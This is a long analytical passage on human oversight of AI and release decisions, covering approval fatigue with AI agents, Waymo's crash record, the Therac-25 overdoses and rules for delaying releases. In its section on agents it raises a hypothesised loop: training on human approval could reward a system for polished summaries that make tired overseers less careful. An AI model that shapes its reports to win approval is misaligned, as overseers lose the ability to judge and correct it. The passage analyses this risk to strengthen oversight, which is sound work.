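Another set of conditions puts more weight on the overseer's state of mind. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Sarah Sterz and others, who hold that overseers are effective only if they have the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. A tired overseer lacks that control, and one who gets a bonus for speed may lack the motivation.

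Faas and colleagues also asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The four small workshops recorded how people experienced the task, not how many errors they caught, so they don't show whether selective checking is safer. They do suggest that requiring someone to check everything may create a job that people don't want to do and don't think they are doing well.

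Most of these conditions depend on the employer. A physician who needs three minutes to review a renewal properly can review 160 in an eight-hour shift without a break. If her manager assigns her 480, she has one minute for each, however hard she works. The manager can hire more reviewers, restrict the system to fewer patients, or accept that most renewals won't be reviewed properly.

### When the system is an agent

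The problem is more severe with AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies build and use agents today makes effective oversight harder.

Part of the trouble is that an agent can produce plans, reasoning, commands to other software and messages to other agents faster than a person can read them. If an agent took 300 actions in an hour and each took 30 seconds to review, the overseer would need two and a half hours to check them all. Developers reduce the load by having the agent ask for approval only at certain points, but users who see these requests repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

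Long tasks are also harder to oversee. To judge the fortieth step, the overseer has to remember the plan and what the agent has already done, and predict what the step will lead to. An agent that reorganises a hospital's scan appointments might postpone the same patient's scan by two days on five occasions. Each delay looks harmless, but together they make a patient with a suspected tumour wait ten days longer.

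Mitchell and colleagues also extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice, arguing that people who rely on agents may gradually lose the skills they need to supervise them. They hypothesize a feedback loop as well, though they did not observe it in a deployed system. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever comes with a confident, readable summary, training may reward the system for writing such summaries. Those summaries could then make the next overseer less careful.

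The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are again for organisations to carry out. Developers could limit what an agent may do without permission, group related actions so a person can judge them together, and ask for the user's view before showing the agent's recommendation. Deployers could require breaks, rotate staff, have experts regularly do the task without AI, and make sure overseers don't profit from approving. They could also plant known errors during ordinary work to see whether overseers still notice them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring reviewers in such ways is workplace surveillance, and that managers may misuse the data or turn it into a target that staff learn to game.

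One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts in the world and the user has to keep up. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how well people will adapt. Some of the evidence they cite is early or is programmers' own accounts of working with coding agents, and a hospital with trained overseers and a slower agent might do better.

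For systems in which several agents interact, Gaube and colleagues suggest setting limits on the agents before anyone uses them. An agent with no access to a drug-ordering system can't order the wrong drug, so no reviewer has to be on duty to stop it.

### Institutions fail too

But institutions aren't reliable either. The company that employed the Tempe operator had an inadequate safety culture, according to the NTSB, and neither the state nor the federal regulator made up for it. At Three Mile Island, managers put off a repair. Institutions also often have a stake in the outcome. A hospital that has paid for a system, or a company racing to get one onto the road, may not want to find out that its reviewers catch nothing. When a committee sets a bad limit, the mistake affects every patient.

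Institutions are also further from the people at risk, and a committee cannot step in within seconds, as a driver does when braking for a pedestrian. A safety committee that reviews monthly totals may learn that a drug was wrong for a patient only after she has died, whereas a nurse at the bedside might have noticed in time.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to the standard remedies of safety engineering, including training and procedures, and argue that these too can worsen the problem they are meant to reduce. For example, a hospital might respond to a missed bleed by giving radiologists a longer checklist, which would leave them less time to look at the scan.

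Critics of relying on a lone reviewer mostly argue for combining individual review with institutional oversight. Gaube and colleagues propose at least three layers. A radiologist corrects a wrong report before it reaches the patient. A technical team looks for patterns across many reports and can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance staff enforce the law and the contract, and can insist on changes that the technical team would rather postpone. Each layer passes on what it learns. For example, a radiologist who sees the software miss a small bleed can report it, and the technical team can warn other radiologists if it finds the same mistake in 30 more scans.

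When several people share oversight, each may assume that someone else is checking. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk while working through an example of AI in hiring with two designated overseers, and they concluded that organisations need to define who is responsible for what.

Someone outside the institution also has to check its plans. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to explain how they would manage the risk of inattentive operators before testing on public roads. It also recommended that a group of experts evaluate each plan before the state grants a permit. Under that rule, Uber would have had to explain in advance what would protect a pedestrian when the operator looked away.

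## The case for fewer human checks where machines are safer

Requiring a company to defend its safety plan before it tests a self-driving car takes time, and people keep dying on the roads in the meantime. Some researchers, companies and politicians think safety debates overlook these deaths. They would compare a machine with the actual alternative, which may be a drowsy driver or no doctor at all. If the machine does better, requiring a person to approve its decisions, or delaying its release until it is nearly perfect, can cause more deaths than it prevents.

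### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

The best-known version of this argument comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the earlier release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

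Some simple arithmetic shows where numbers this large come from. Let *H* be the number of people who would die in a year if humans did all the driving, *s* the share of driving that automated cars take over, and *r* their death rate relative to human drivers. The number of deaths is then

*H* × [1 − *s*(1 − *r*)]

About 35,200 people died on American roads in the year before work began on RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, according to the report. If cars that are 10% safer than human drivers did 5% of the driving, they would save 176 lives a year. Even if they replaced every human driver, they would save only 3,520 a year. Saving hundreds of thousands of lives therefore depends mostly on the cars becoming more common and much more than 10% safer after release.

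The model doesn't establish that this will happen. RAND notes that it does not predict how fast automated cars will spread or improve. Users enter their own assumptions about that, how much people will drive, and how quickly ordinary cars will become safer. The argument for early release is strongest if developers learn things from public driving that they can't learn from simulation or supervised tests, and weaker if an early crash puts people off the technology. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) points out that two notorious crashes, one involving Uber and the other Cruise, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

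A regulator would also need to know that a car is 10% safer before releasing it. Kalra and Paddock's earlier RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, found that demonstrating reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far. So a regulator who adopted the 10% rule would have to judge cars on other evidence, such as minor crashes and simulations, and might release a car that is less safe than a human driver.

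### Waymo's record

There is now much more evidence than in 2017, but nearly all of it comes from one company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

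| Type of crash | Reduction against the human benchmark | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 86% | 56 |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 |

Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the injury figure for human drivers to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

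The estimated reduction in serious injuries is based on few crashes, about 3 compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Even if the benchmark were exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction would run from about 85% to 99%. For injuries of any severity, Waymo had about 183 crashes compared with an expected 1,024, so the interval would be narrower, from 79% to 85%.

These totals use the methods of a peer-reviewed paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, who in 2025 analysed the first 56.7 million driverless miles. The largest reduction they found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

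Teoh and his co-authors work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, so their preprint is a useful check on the company's figures. They studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that a reasonable person would have or might have done so in 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies.

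Teoh and colleagues counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo had two crashes in about half a million miles, too few to tell whether it did better or worse than human drivers.

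### What could be wrong with the comparison

Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes by human drivers can't explain much of its advantage. Without the correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

The choice of streets matters more than the correction for unreported crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. The correction accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest presumably arises because Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the busy areas where its cars drive, whereas the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, would still be about half of the lower benchmark. But a claim like "90% fewer injury crashes in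 San Francisco" depends heavily on which areas the human benchmark covers.

Neither comparison covers freeways or much snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the speed limit was missing for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Waymo's record so far therefore doesn't show whether it would do well or badly on freeways or in heavy snow.

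The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a self-driving car can beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive person. The right comparison depends on whom the car replaces. Someone leaving a bar may otherwise drive home drunk, but someone ordering a robotaxi at noon would probably have taken a cab with a sober driver. The newness of Waymo's cars seems to matter less. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, still under review when Waymo cited it, found that its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than humans driving recent models.

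Empty cars complicate the injury figures, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from several companies with human ones. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity. They cannot explain the lower rate of crashes, though, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless the empty trips add a lot of traffic. At Waymo's reported injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile they replaced to cancel out the gain.

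Driverless cars can also have human help. A Waymo car can contact a remote worker for information in a confusing situation, and the company credits this with helping it expand safely. Waymo's crash record is evidence for removing the driver, but not the remote staff. Federal crash reports don't distinguish between remote workers who give advice and those who steer, so outsiders can't easily tell how much remote workers contribute.

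The evidence is weakest on deaths, the outcome Kalra and Groves counted. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance, at the rate in the study's data. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had about a one in three chance of having none. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

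None of this automatically applies to other companies. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and its competitors don't, so no one can calculate how often their cars crash. Jang therefore compares types of crash instead of rates. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were far less often the vehicle that ran into the other. That result held when Jang left out Waymo, though with much more uncertainty. This is encouraging, but a company whose cars had every type of crash twice as often would show the same mix.

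Even with these qualifications, Waymo has good evidence that putting human drivers back in control would cause more injuries on the streets where it operates. In an earlier update, when its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. If that is right, and human drivers would have covered the same miles, taking the cars off the road for a year would mean about 45 more such crashes. Jonathan Adkins, the head of GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes tens of thousands of deaths.

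David Harkey, the president of IIHS, agrees in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But he says the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### When the alternative is no clinician

Without software, patients may wait several months for care or receive none. Requiring a clinician to approve every output then limits care to the patients clinicians have time for.

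Suppose 1,000 people need a treatment decision, and the available clinicians can handle 400. In this invented example, 1% of patients come to serious harm if a clinician checks the software's decision, 2% if the software decides alone, and 5% if nobody treats them.

| Policy | Patients seriously harmed |
|---|---|
| A clinician approves 400 cases and 600 people get no care | 34 |
| The software decides all 1,000 cases alone | 20 |
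| A clinician approves 400 cases and the software decides 600 alone | 16 |

In this example, the clinician halves the risk for every patient she sees, but making her approval compulsory produces the worst result. Under the best policy, she sees the patients who need her most. The access argument therefore counts against making approval a condition of care, but not against having clinicians check what they can.

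Health authorities already accept a version of this argument. In 2021 the World Health Organization conditionally recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when health workers screen people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. Many places with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists. The software's result only determines who gets a further test, so a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary test rather than months of unnecessary drugs. A missed case is more dangerous, because the patient may go home untreated and infect others.

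A developer who relies on this argument has to show that its users would otherwise have gone without care. In Utah, someone who renews a prescription through Doctronic may have a doctor whose office would have renewed it after a phone call, in which case the service only spares her some inconvenience. The company could look for hospital admissions and gaps in treatment among similar patients who can't use the service, or offer places at random to people on a waiting list and track the health of everyone on it.

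The developer also has to measure the software's errors in the patients who lack care, rather than those who are easiest to study. People without a regular doctor may be sicker and have patchier records, and a system that does well on complete records may miss a dangerous drug interaction if nobody recorded one of the drugs. Trials of AI in screening and clinics can measure some of these errors, but only if they compare the software with the care people would otherwise have received.

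A correct diagnosis helps little if the patient can't get treatment, such as drugs for tuberculosis. A town's lack of a clinic also can't justify using an app if the health service closed the clinic because it had the app.

### The opposition to slowing frontier releases

Opponents of slowing down frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, similarly argue that people lose benefits by waiting. A delay postpones whatever the model would have contributed to medicine, science or ordinary work. It also keeps the model from people who would use it for defence, such as finding and fixing security flaws in a hospital's software before attackers exploit them. And if foreign competitors carry on, a country that waits may lose its lead without making the world safer.

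In his 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended releasing models that anyone can download, a more permissive policy than releasing models without delay. He argued that open release spreads the benefits of AI more widely, and that wide deployment lets large institutions keep smaller bad actors in check. He also thought that closing American models to keep them from China would fail and would only disadvantage the United States and its allies.

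US President Donald Trump has put more weight on foreign competition. An executive order he signed in January 2025 made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". His administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, describes a race whose winner will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan favours AI tools for defending critical infrastructure. Although it opposes delay, it also calls on the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

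The claim about lost benefits is plausible, but nobody has a measure for a frontier model like Waymo's for its cars, which compares harms per mile with a human benchmark. One model may help a doctor, a student and a criminal on the same day, and there is no obvious unit for adding up the results. Developers could measure particular uses, such as how many security flaws a hospital's staff fix with and without the model. Good results would support releasing the model for that use, but would be weak evidence about other uses.

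Defensive uses support staged release more than immediate general release. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, the developer can first give the model to the people who maintain that software, so they can fix the flaws before others get access. This provides much of the defensive benefit, although small hospitals and volunteer programmers may be left out of the first group. The argument for immediate general release is stronger when attackers already have an equally good model.

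The argument about foreign competitors depends on what they would do during the delay. A two-month hold gives up little if a competitor is two years behind, but it might achieve nothing if the competitor is two weeks behind and would release a similar model with weaker safeguards. The argument also depends on whether the competitor is racing partly because it expects its opponents not to wait, since every country could use the same reasoning to justify never stopping.

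### Where an average gain is not enough

A system can have a good average record and still carry a small chance of disaster. Suppose a system saves 50 lives every year but also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year, twice the number of lives saved. Yet the system has a 99% chance of getting through its first ten years without the accident, and anyone judging it by its record would then conclude that it had saved 500 lives.

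Waymo's 271 million miles are good evidence about ordinary crashes, which happen often enough to estimate their rate, but much weaker evidence about a faulty update that makes thousands of cars fail at once. It would be unreasonable to wait for statistics on harm from a frontier model that might help someone cause an epidemic, because the first event could be the catastrophe. For such harms, the case for safety has to rest on other things, such as tests of what the model can do and limits on how many people one failure can affect.

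Total deaths can also fall while the risk to some groups rises. If a new kind of car saved 100 passengers a year and killed 20 more pedestrians, there would be 80 fewer deaths, but pedestrians would be in more danger so that people who chose to ride could be safer. In Waymo's case, pedestrians appear to be safer too. The results for cyclists show why developers need to report each group separately and have enough data to do it. In the IIHS study, Waymo had three cyclist crashes and a rate 19% above the human one, with an interval from 62% lower to almost four times as high. A clear reduction appears only in the company's own data, which cover more miles.

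Patients can sometimes accept a risk for themselves. Someone who can't get an appointment may reasonably choose software that is wrong 2% of the time over no treatment, as long as she knows that is the choice. But a person who has never used a frontier model has no such choice about the risk that it will help a stranger carry out an attack. She may gain nothing from an early release, and the developer can't justify the risk to her by showing that its customers are better off.

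## The case for holding a release until safety is shown

Someone who gains nothing from a system and never agreed to its risks can reasonably ask the developer to show that it is safe before releasing it. On this view, the developer carries the burden of proof and should hold the system back as long as nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

The developer knows most about the system, can run tests that a hospital can't, and makes money from the release. If a system instead stays in use until someone shows that it is harmful, injured patients and their doctors have to find the evidence, often without access to the software or to reports of other injuries.

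### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25, the radiation machine that Elish contrasts with Three Mile Island, shows how long this can take. It treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, a turntable moved magnets into place to spread the beam. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current, and other equipment on the turntable converted the beam into X-rays and evened it out. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a dangerously concentrated beam could hit the patient.

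The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent radiation overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software in the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all of those protections. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of the new machines, and six patients received massive overdoses.

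| Date | Place | What people concluded at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | AECL told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | AECL suspected a faulty position switch but couldn't reproduce the failure |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | AECL ruled out the machine, and the hospital settled on "cause unknown" |
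| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | The hospital's physicist traced the overdose to the software |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Staff began to suspect that the machine had also caused the 1985 injury |

The physicist in Marietta later estimated that the patient there had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A normal treatment is about 200 rads. She lost a breast and the use of her arm.

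In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, corrected it, and switched on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed a dose far below the one she had requested, along with "Malfunction 54", an error the hospital's manuals didn't explain. She pressed the key to continue, as she usually did when the machine paused. The patient, who died five months later, was already getting up to look for help, but she couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

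Three weeks after that treatment, the same thing happened to another of her patients, who died within a month. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service immediately. He and the operator worked out that the overdose occurred only when she corrected the entry quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the error until Hager told them to type faster.

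The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective on 2 May 1986 and asked AECL for a plan to correct it. Other hospitals kept using their machines, and the sixth overdose happened while the FDA and AECL were exchanging drafts of the plan. The FDA did not ask AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment until 10 February 1987, nine months after it had declared the machine defective and 20 months after the first overdose. Canada's regulator made the same request.

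### Why each injury looked like an isolated case

Radiation burns take time to develop, and doctors can mistake them for something else. In Yakima, the staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the striped red mark on her hip, and found that they didn't.

The hospitals also didn't know about injuries at the others. In February 1986, AECL wrote to Yakima that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". A month later its staff told Hager they knew of no overdoses. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury, and the Marietta patient had sued the company. American hospitals had no duty to report such injuries to the manufacturer or the FDA until the law changed in 1990.

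AECL's assurances made hospitals less suspicious. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL modified the position switches and claimed to have made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000, although it had never established what caused the accident. Yakima's physicist later cited this claim as one reason the staff hadn't believed their patient had received an overdose.

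The machine's ordinary record was also misleading. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. Harmless malfunctions were so common that operators stopped worrying about them. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 on some days.

After the Hamilton accident, an independent consultant recommended a separate device to check the turntable's position, and Canada's regulator asked AECL to install one, but AECL didn't do so at the time. The regulator also wanted certain malfunctions to end the treatment, so that an operator couldn't continue by pressing a key. AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could continue this way from five to three.

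Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents. The case is famous because it went so badly, so we can't infer from it how often early releases end in disaster. But it shows that harm can continue for many months after the first injury, even when doctors are treating the victims and suspect something is wrong.

### A rule for waiting

Delaying the Therac-25 would have had a downside, because the machine also treated patients successfully. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the developer could learn from it and what people lose in the meantime.

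Suppose a developer can release a system now or spend *w* months testing it first. The system is harmful with probability *p* and otherwise safe. If a harmful system is released, it does harm *h* each month for the *d* months until someone detects the problem and stops it. It may also cause an irreversible loss *I* that stopping it won't prevent, such as the damage from downloaded copies of a dangerous model, which the developer can't recall. Deaths are also irreversible, but they count toward *h* if stopping the system prevents further deaths.

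Releasing a harmful system therefore costs *h* × *d* + *I*. If the test has a chance *s* of revealing the problem, waiting avoids that loss with probability *p* × *s*. On the other hand, if the system is safe, which has probability 1 − *p*, waiting deprives people of its monthly benefit *b* for *w* months. So it is better to wait if

*p* × *s* × (*h* × *d* + *I*) > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *w*

In an invented example with harms and benefits measured in years of healthy life, *p* is 5%, *s* is 80%, *h* is 40, *d* is 3 months, *b* is 10 and *w* is 2 months.

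| Case | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Expected benefit lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No irreversible loss (*I* = 0) | 4.8 | 19 | Release now |
| Large irreversible loss (*I* = 2,000) | 84.8 | 19 | Wait |
| *I* = 0, but detection takes 20 months | 32 | 19 | Wait |
| *I* = 2,000, but the test reveals nothing | 0 | 19 | Release now |

The developer shouldn't wait more than about two weeks for this test if there is no irreversible loss, but it would be worth waiting almost nine months if that loss were 2,000. Slow detection can also justify a delay. If stopping the system took as long as stopping routine use of the Therac-25 did, waiting would be better even with no irreversible loss (*I* = 0).

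If the test provides no information, waiting is never better, however terrible the possible harm, because the developer would release the same system two months later knowing no more than before. The rule only compares releasing the system now with releasing it after a test, so it doesn't show that releasing it is wise. When *I* is 2,000, the expected loss from release is 106 and the expected benefit is 9.5 a month. If the system would be useful for less than about 11 months, never releasing it would be better.

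### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that testing itself costs nothing and that people never recover the benefits they miss during the delay. It also treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 years of healthy life as no worse than losing 100 years for certain. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is worse than a certain loss of the same average size would wait longer.

The rule also assumes no false alarms. Suppose instead that the test wrongly fails 5% of safe systems, and that each would have been useful for another five years. The expected loss from waiting then rises from 19 to 47.5. When *I* is 2,000, waiting is still better unless the false alarm rate exceeds about 11.5%. A cautious test can therefore do more harm than good if it often rejects useful systems and nobody can appeal the result.

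The hardest number to estimate is usually *p*. In the example with the large irreversible loss, waiting is better if *p* is above about 1.2%, and few people could confidently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk in a new system. In its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, and the chance that it would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. Both estimates were for single events, not the whole machine, but a company that believed *p* was anywhere near that low would release immediately in every case in the table.

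So the result depends heavily on who estimates *p*. If the burden of proof is on the developer, the developer can't just assert a low number and has to produce evidence that someone else can check.

### Learning by waiting or by using

Economists have built more elaborate models of the same choice and reached opposite conclusions. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that could raise productivity in many industries but has risks that society learns about over time. They find that the best path for adoption is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and speeding up later. A slow start makes it easier to change course before many industries depend on the technology, as Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains.

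Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, if a technology's possible damage is large and proportional to its productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. In their model, the potential damage grows along with the benefits.

They also find that companies left to themselves adopt the technology inefficiently if they don't pay for all the harm it causes. Under the rule for waiting, society should wait in the example with the large irreversible loss, because 84.8 is greater than 19. But a developer that would pay for a tenth of the harm and receive half of the benefit would compare about 8.5 with 9.5 and release the system, even if it were completely honest about the risk.

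Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), he shows that learning mainly from real use generally favours faster adoption, because regulators discover the harms sooner and people get the benefits sooner. He adds that the argument is stronger if society can reverse the adoption.

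Gans describes systems for which the rule's *s* is close to zero before release. That can happen even with careful testing. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as conditions nobody thought of, rather than from coding errors. Testing software against its requirements won't reveal a missing requirement.

But learning from use can be slow, as it was with the Therac-25. AECL blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty switch but couldn't confirm it, and after each of the next two overdoses it told the hospital that the machine couldn't have caused it. Faster adoption would have put more patients at risk without necessarily making AECL investigate properly. Gans's argument depends on someone noticing the harm, connecting the cases and acting.

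It also doesn't require releasing a system to everyone. In a commentary for a general audience, Gans (2024) recommends running more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, and making AI adoption easier to reverse. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made a similar reply to an early version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, suggesting that early but selective adoption could help people learn.

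If laboratory tests have only a 10% chance of revealing the problem in the earlier example with an irreversible loss of 2,000, waiting two months for them isn't worthwhile, because it avoids an expected loss of 10.6 but forgoes 19 in delayed benefits. The developer could instead spend those two months on a trial with a tenth of the users, which has an 80% chance of revealing the problem. If the irreversible loss is proportional to the number of users, the trial avoids an expected loss of about 76 compared with immediate full release and forgoes only about 17 in delayed benefits.

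A small trial helps much less if a few users can cause the whole loss, for example by using a model to start an epidemic. The trial would then reduce the expected loss by only about 4, because the catastrophe would often happen during the trial. Learning from use makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users and that someone can stop, but it works poorly for a harm that a single user could spread around the world.

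In another paper, Gans argues that in many situations, holding companies liable after the fact works better than restricting them in advance. Liability encourages a company to look for problems that only it can find. But AECL did not investigate the Marietta accident when it received notice of the lawsuit in November 1985. Liability also works only if someone can prove what caused the damage and the company owns enough to pay for it.

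### When to hold a release

A hold makes the most sense under four conditions. The Therac-25 met all of them, although some are much easier to recognise in hindsight.

| Condition | Part of the rule | The Therac-25 before its release |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm is plausible | *p*, *h* and *I* | An X-ray-strength beam could reach a patient without the filter |
| People can't easily undo or stop the harm | *d* and *I* | Burns appeared late, and hospitals didn't have to report them |
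| A test could reveal the problem in time | *s* and *w* | Testers could have edited prescriptions in many orders and at different speeds |
| Safeguards or oversight aren't ready | the loss that a safeguard would prevent | No independent device blocked the beam if the software failed |

A harm should count as "plausible" only if someone can describe how it would happen. People can always imagine a new system causing a disaster, and if any such worry were enough to justify a hold, regulators would have to hold every release. The Therac-25 posed a specific danger, because the beam needed for one kind of treatment could kill a patient receiving the other kind.

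The test also has to fit within a reasonable delay. The Therac-20 had the same software error, but its protective circuits kept it from hurting anyone. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on that machine tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, because the students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. This suggests that a few weeks of testing by inexperienced users might have exposed the problem. AECL said it had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, but its quality assurance manager later said this meant 2,700 hours of use. Many hours of similar use can miss an error that appears only after a particular sequence of keystrokes.

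A hold can also be worthwhile when no test would find the problem, if the developer uses the time to add a safeguard. Suppose two months are enough to build one that reduces the irreversible loss in the example from 2,000 to 200. With *p* at 5%, this reduces the expected loss by 90, well above the 19 lost to the delay. The protective circuits on the Therac-20 were this kind of safeguard, because they prevented overdoses from an error that nobody had found yet.

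A hold can cover only part of a product. Utah could allow software to renew antihistamine prescriptions while holding renewals of blood thinners until the developer has tested the software's questions about bleeding. Patients who take only antihistamines would not have to wait.

The conditions also show when a hold would be a mistake. A short trial is usually better than months of testing when a system's errors are mild, people notice them quickly, and operators can restore an earlier version within minutes. And if people are dying for lack of the system, as advocates of automated cars argue, *b* may be large enough to outweigh a serious risk. In other cases, the developer or regulator should state what would end the hold, such as a finished test or a working safeguard, because an open-ended hold can easily become a ban that nobody has had to justify.

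### Safety cases

One way for a developer to meet the burden of proof is to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety engineers use safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil.

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it down into smaller claims that someone can check. For a system that renews prescriptions for blood thinners, the main claim might be that it is no more likely than an ordinary clinic to renew the drug for a patient with dangerous bleeding. The developer could divide this into claims that patients understand the questions about bleeding, that any worrying answer reaches a physician, and that the physician responds before the patient takes more tablets. The developer would then support each claim with evidence, such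 as patient interviews, software tests and records of response times.

The developer also has to state its assumptions. Perhaps it tested the questions only in English, or assumed that a physician is always on duty. A reviewer can then reject the case for Spanish speakers or for weekends, even if the rest of the evidence is good.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis shows why the assumptions matter. It used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a possible accident and traces back the failures that could cause it. The tree included computer failures, but apparently only those caused by hardware. AECL left out remaining programming errors because it assumed that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis therefore omitted the kind of failure that caused the Tyler overdoses, even though the machine relied on software to keep patients safe. An independent reviewer could have objected after reading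 the list of assumptions, without having to find a bug.

A safety case also has to cover the system that people will actually use. AECL reused software from older machines, including the Therac-20, and its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the routines from that model. The Therac-20 software had caused no injuries because other equipment made up for its errors. Similarly, evidence that an AI system is safe under a physician's supervision doesn't show that it is safe on its own. A new version of the model or a new group of patients may also invalidate parts of an old safety case.

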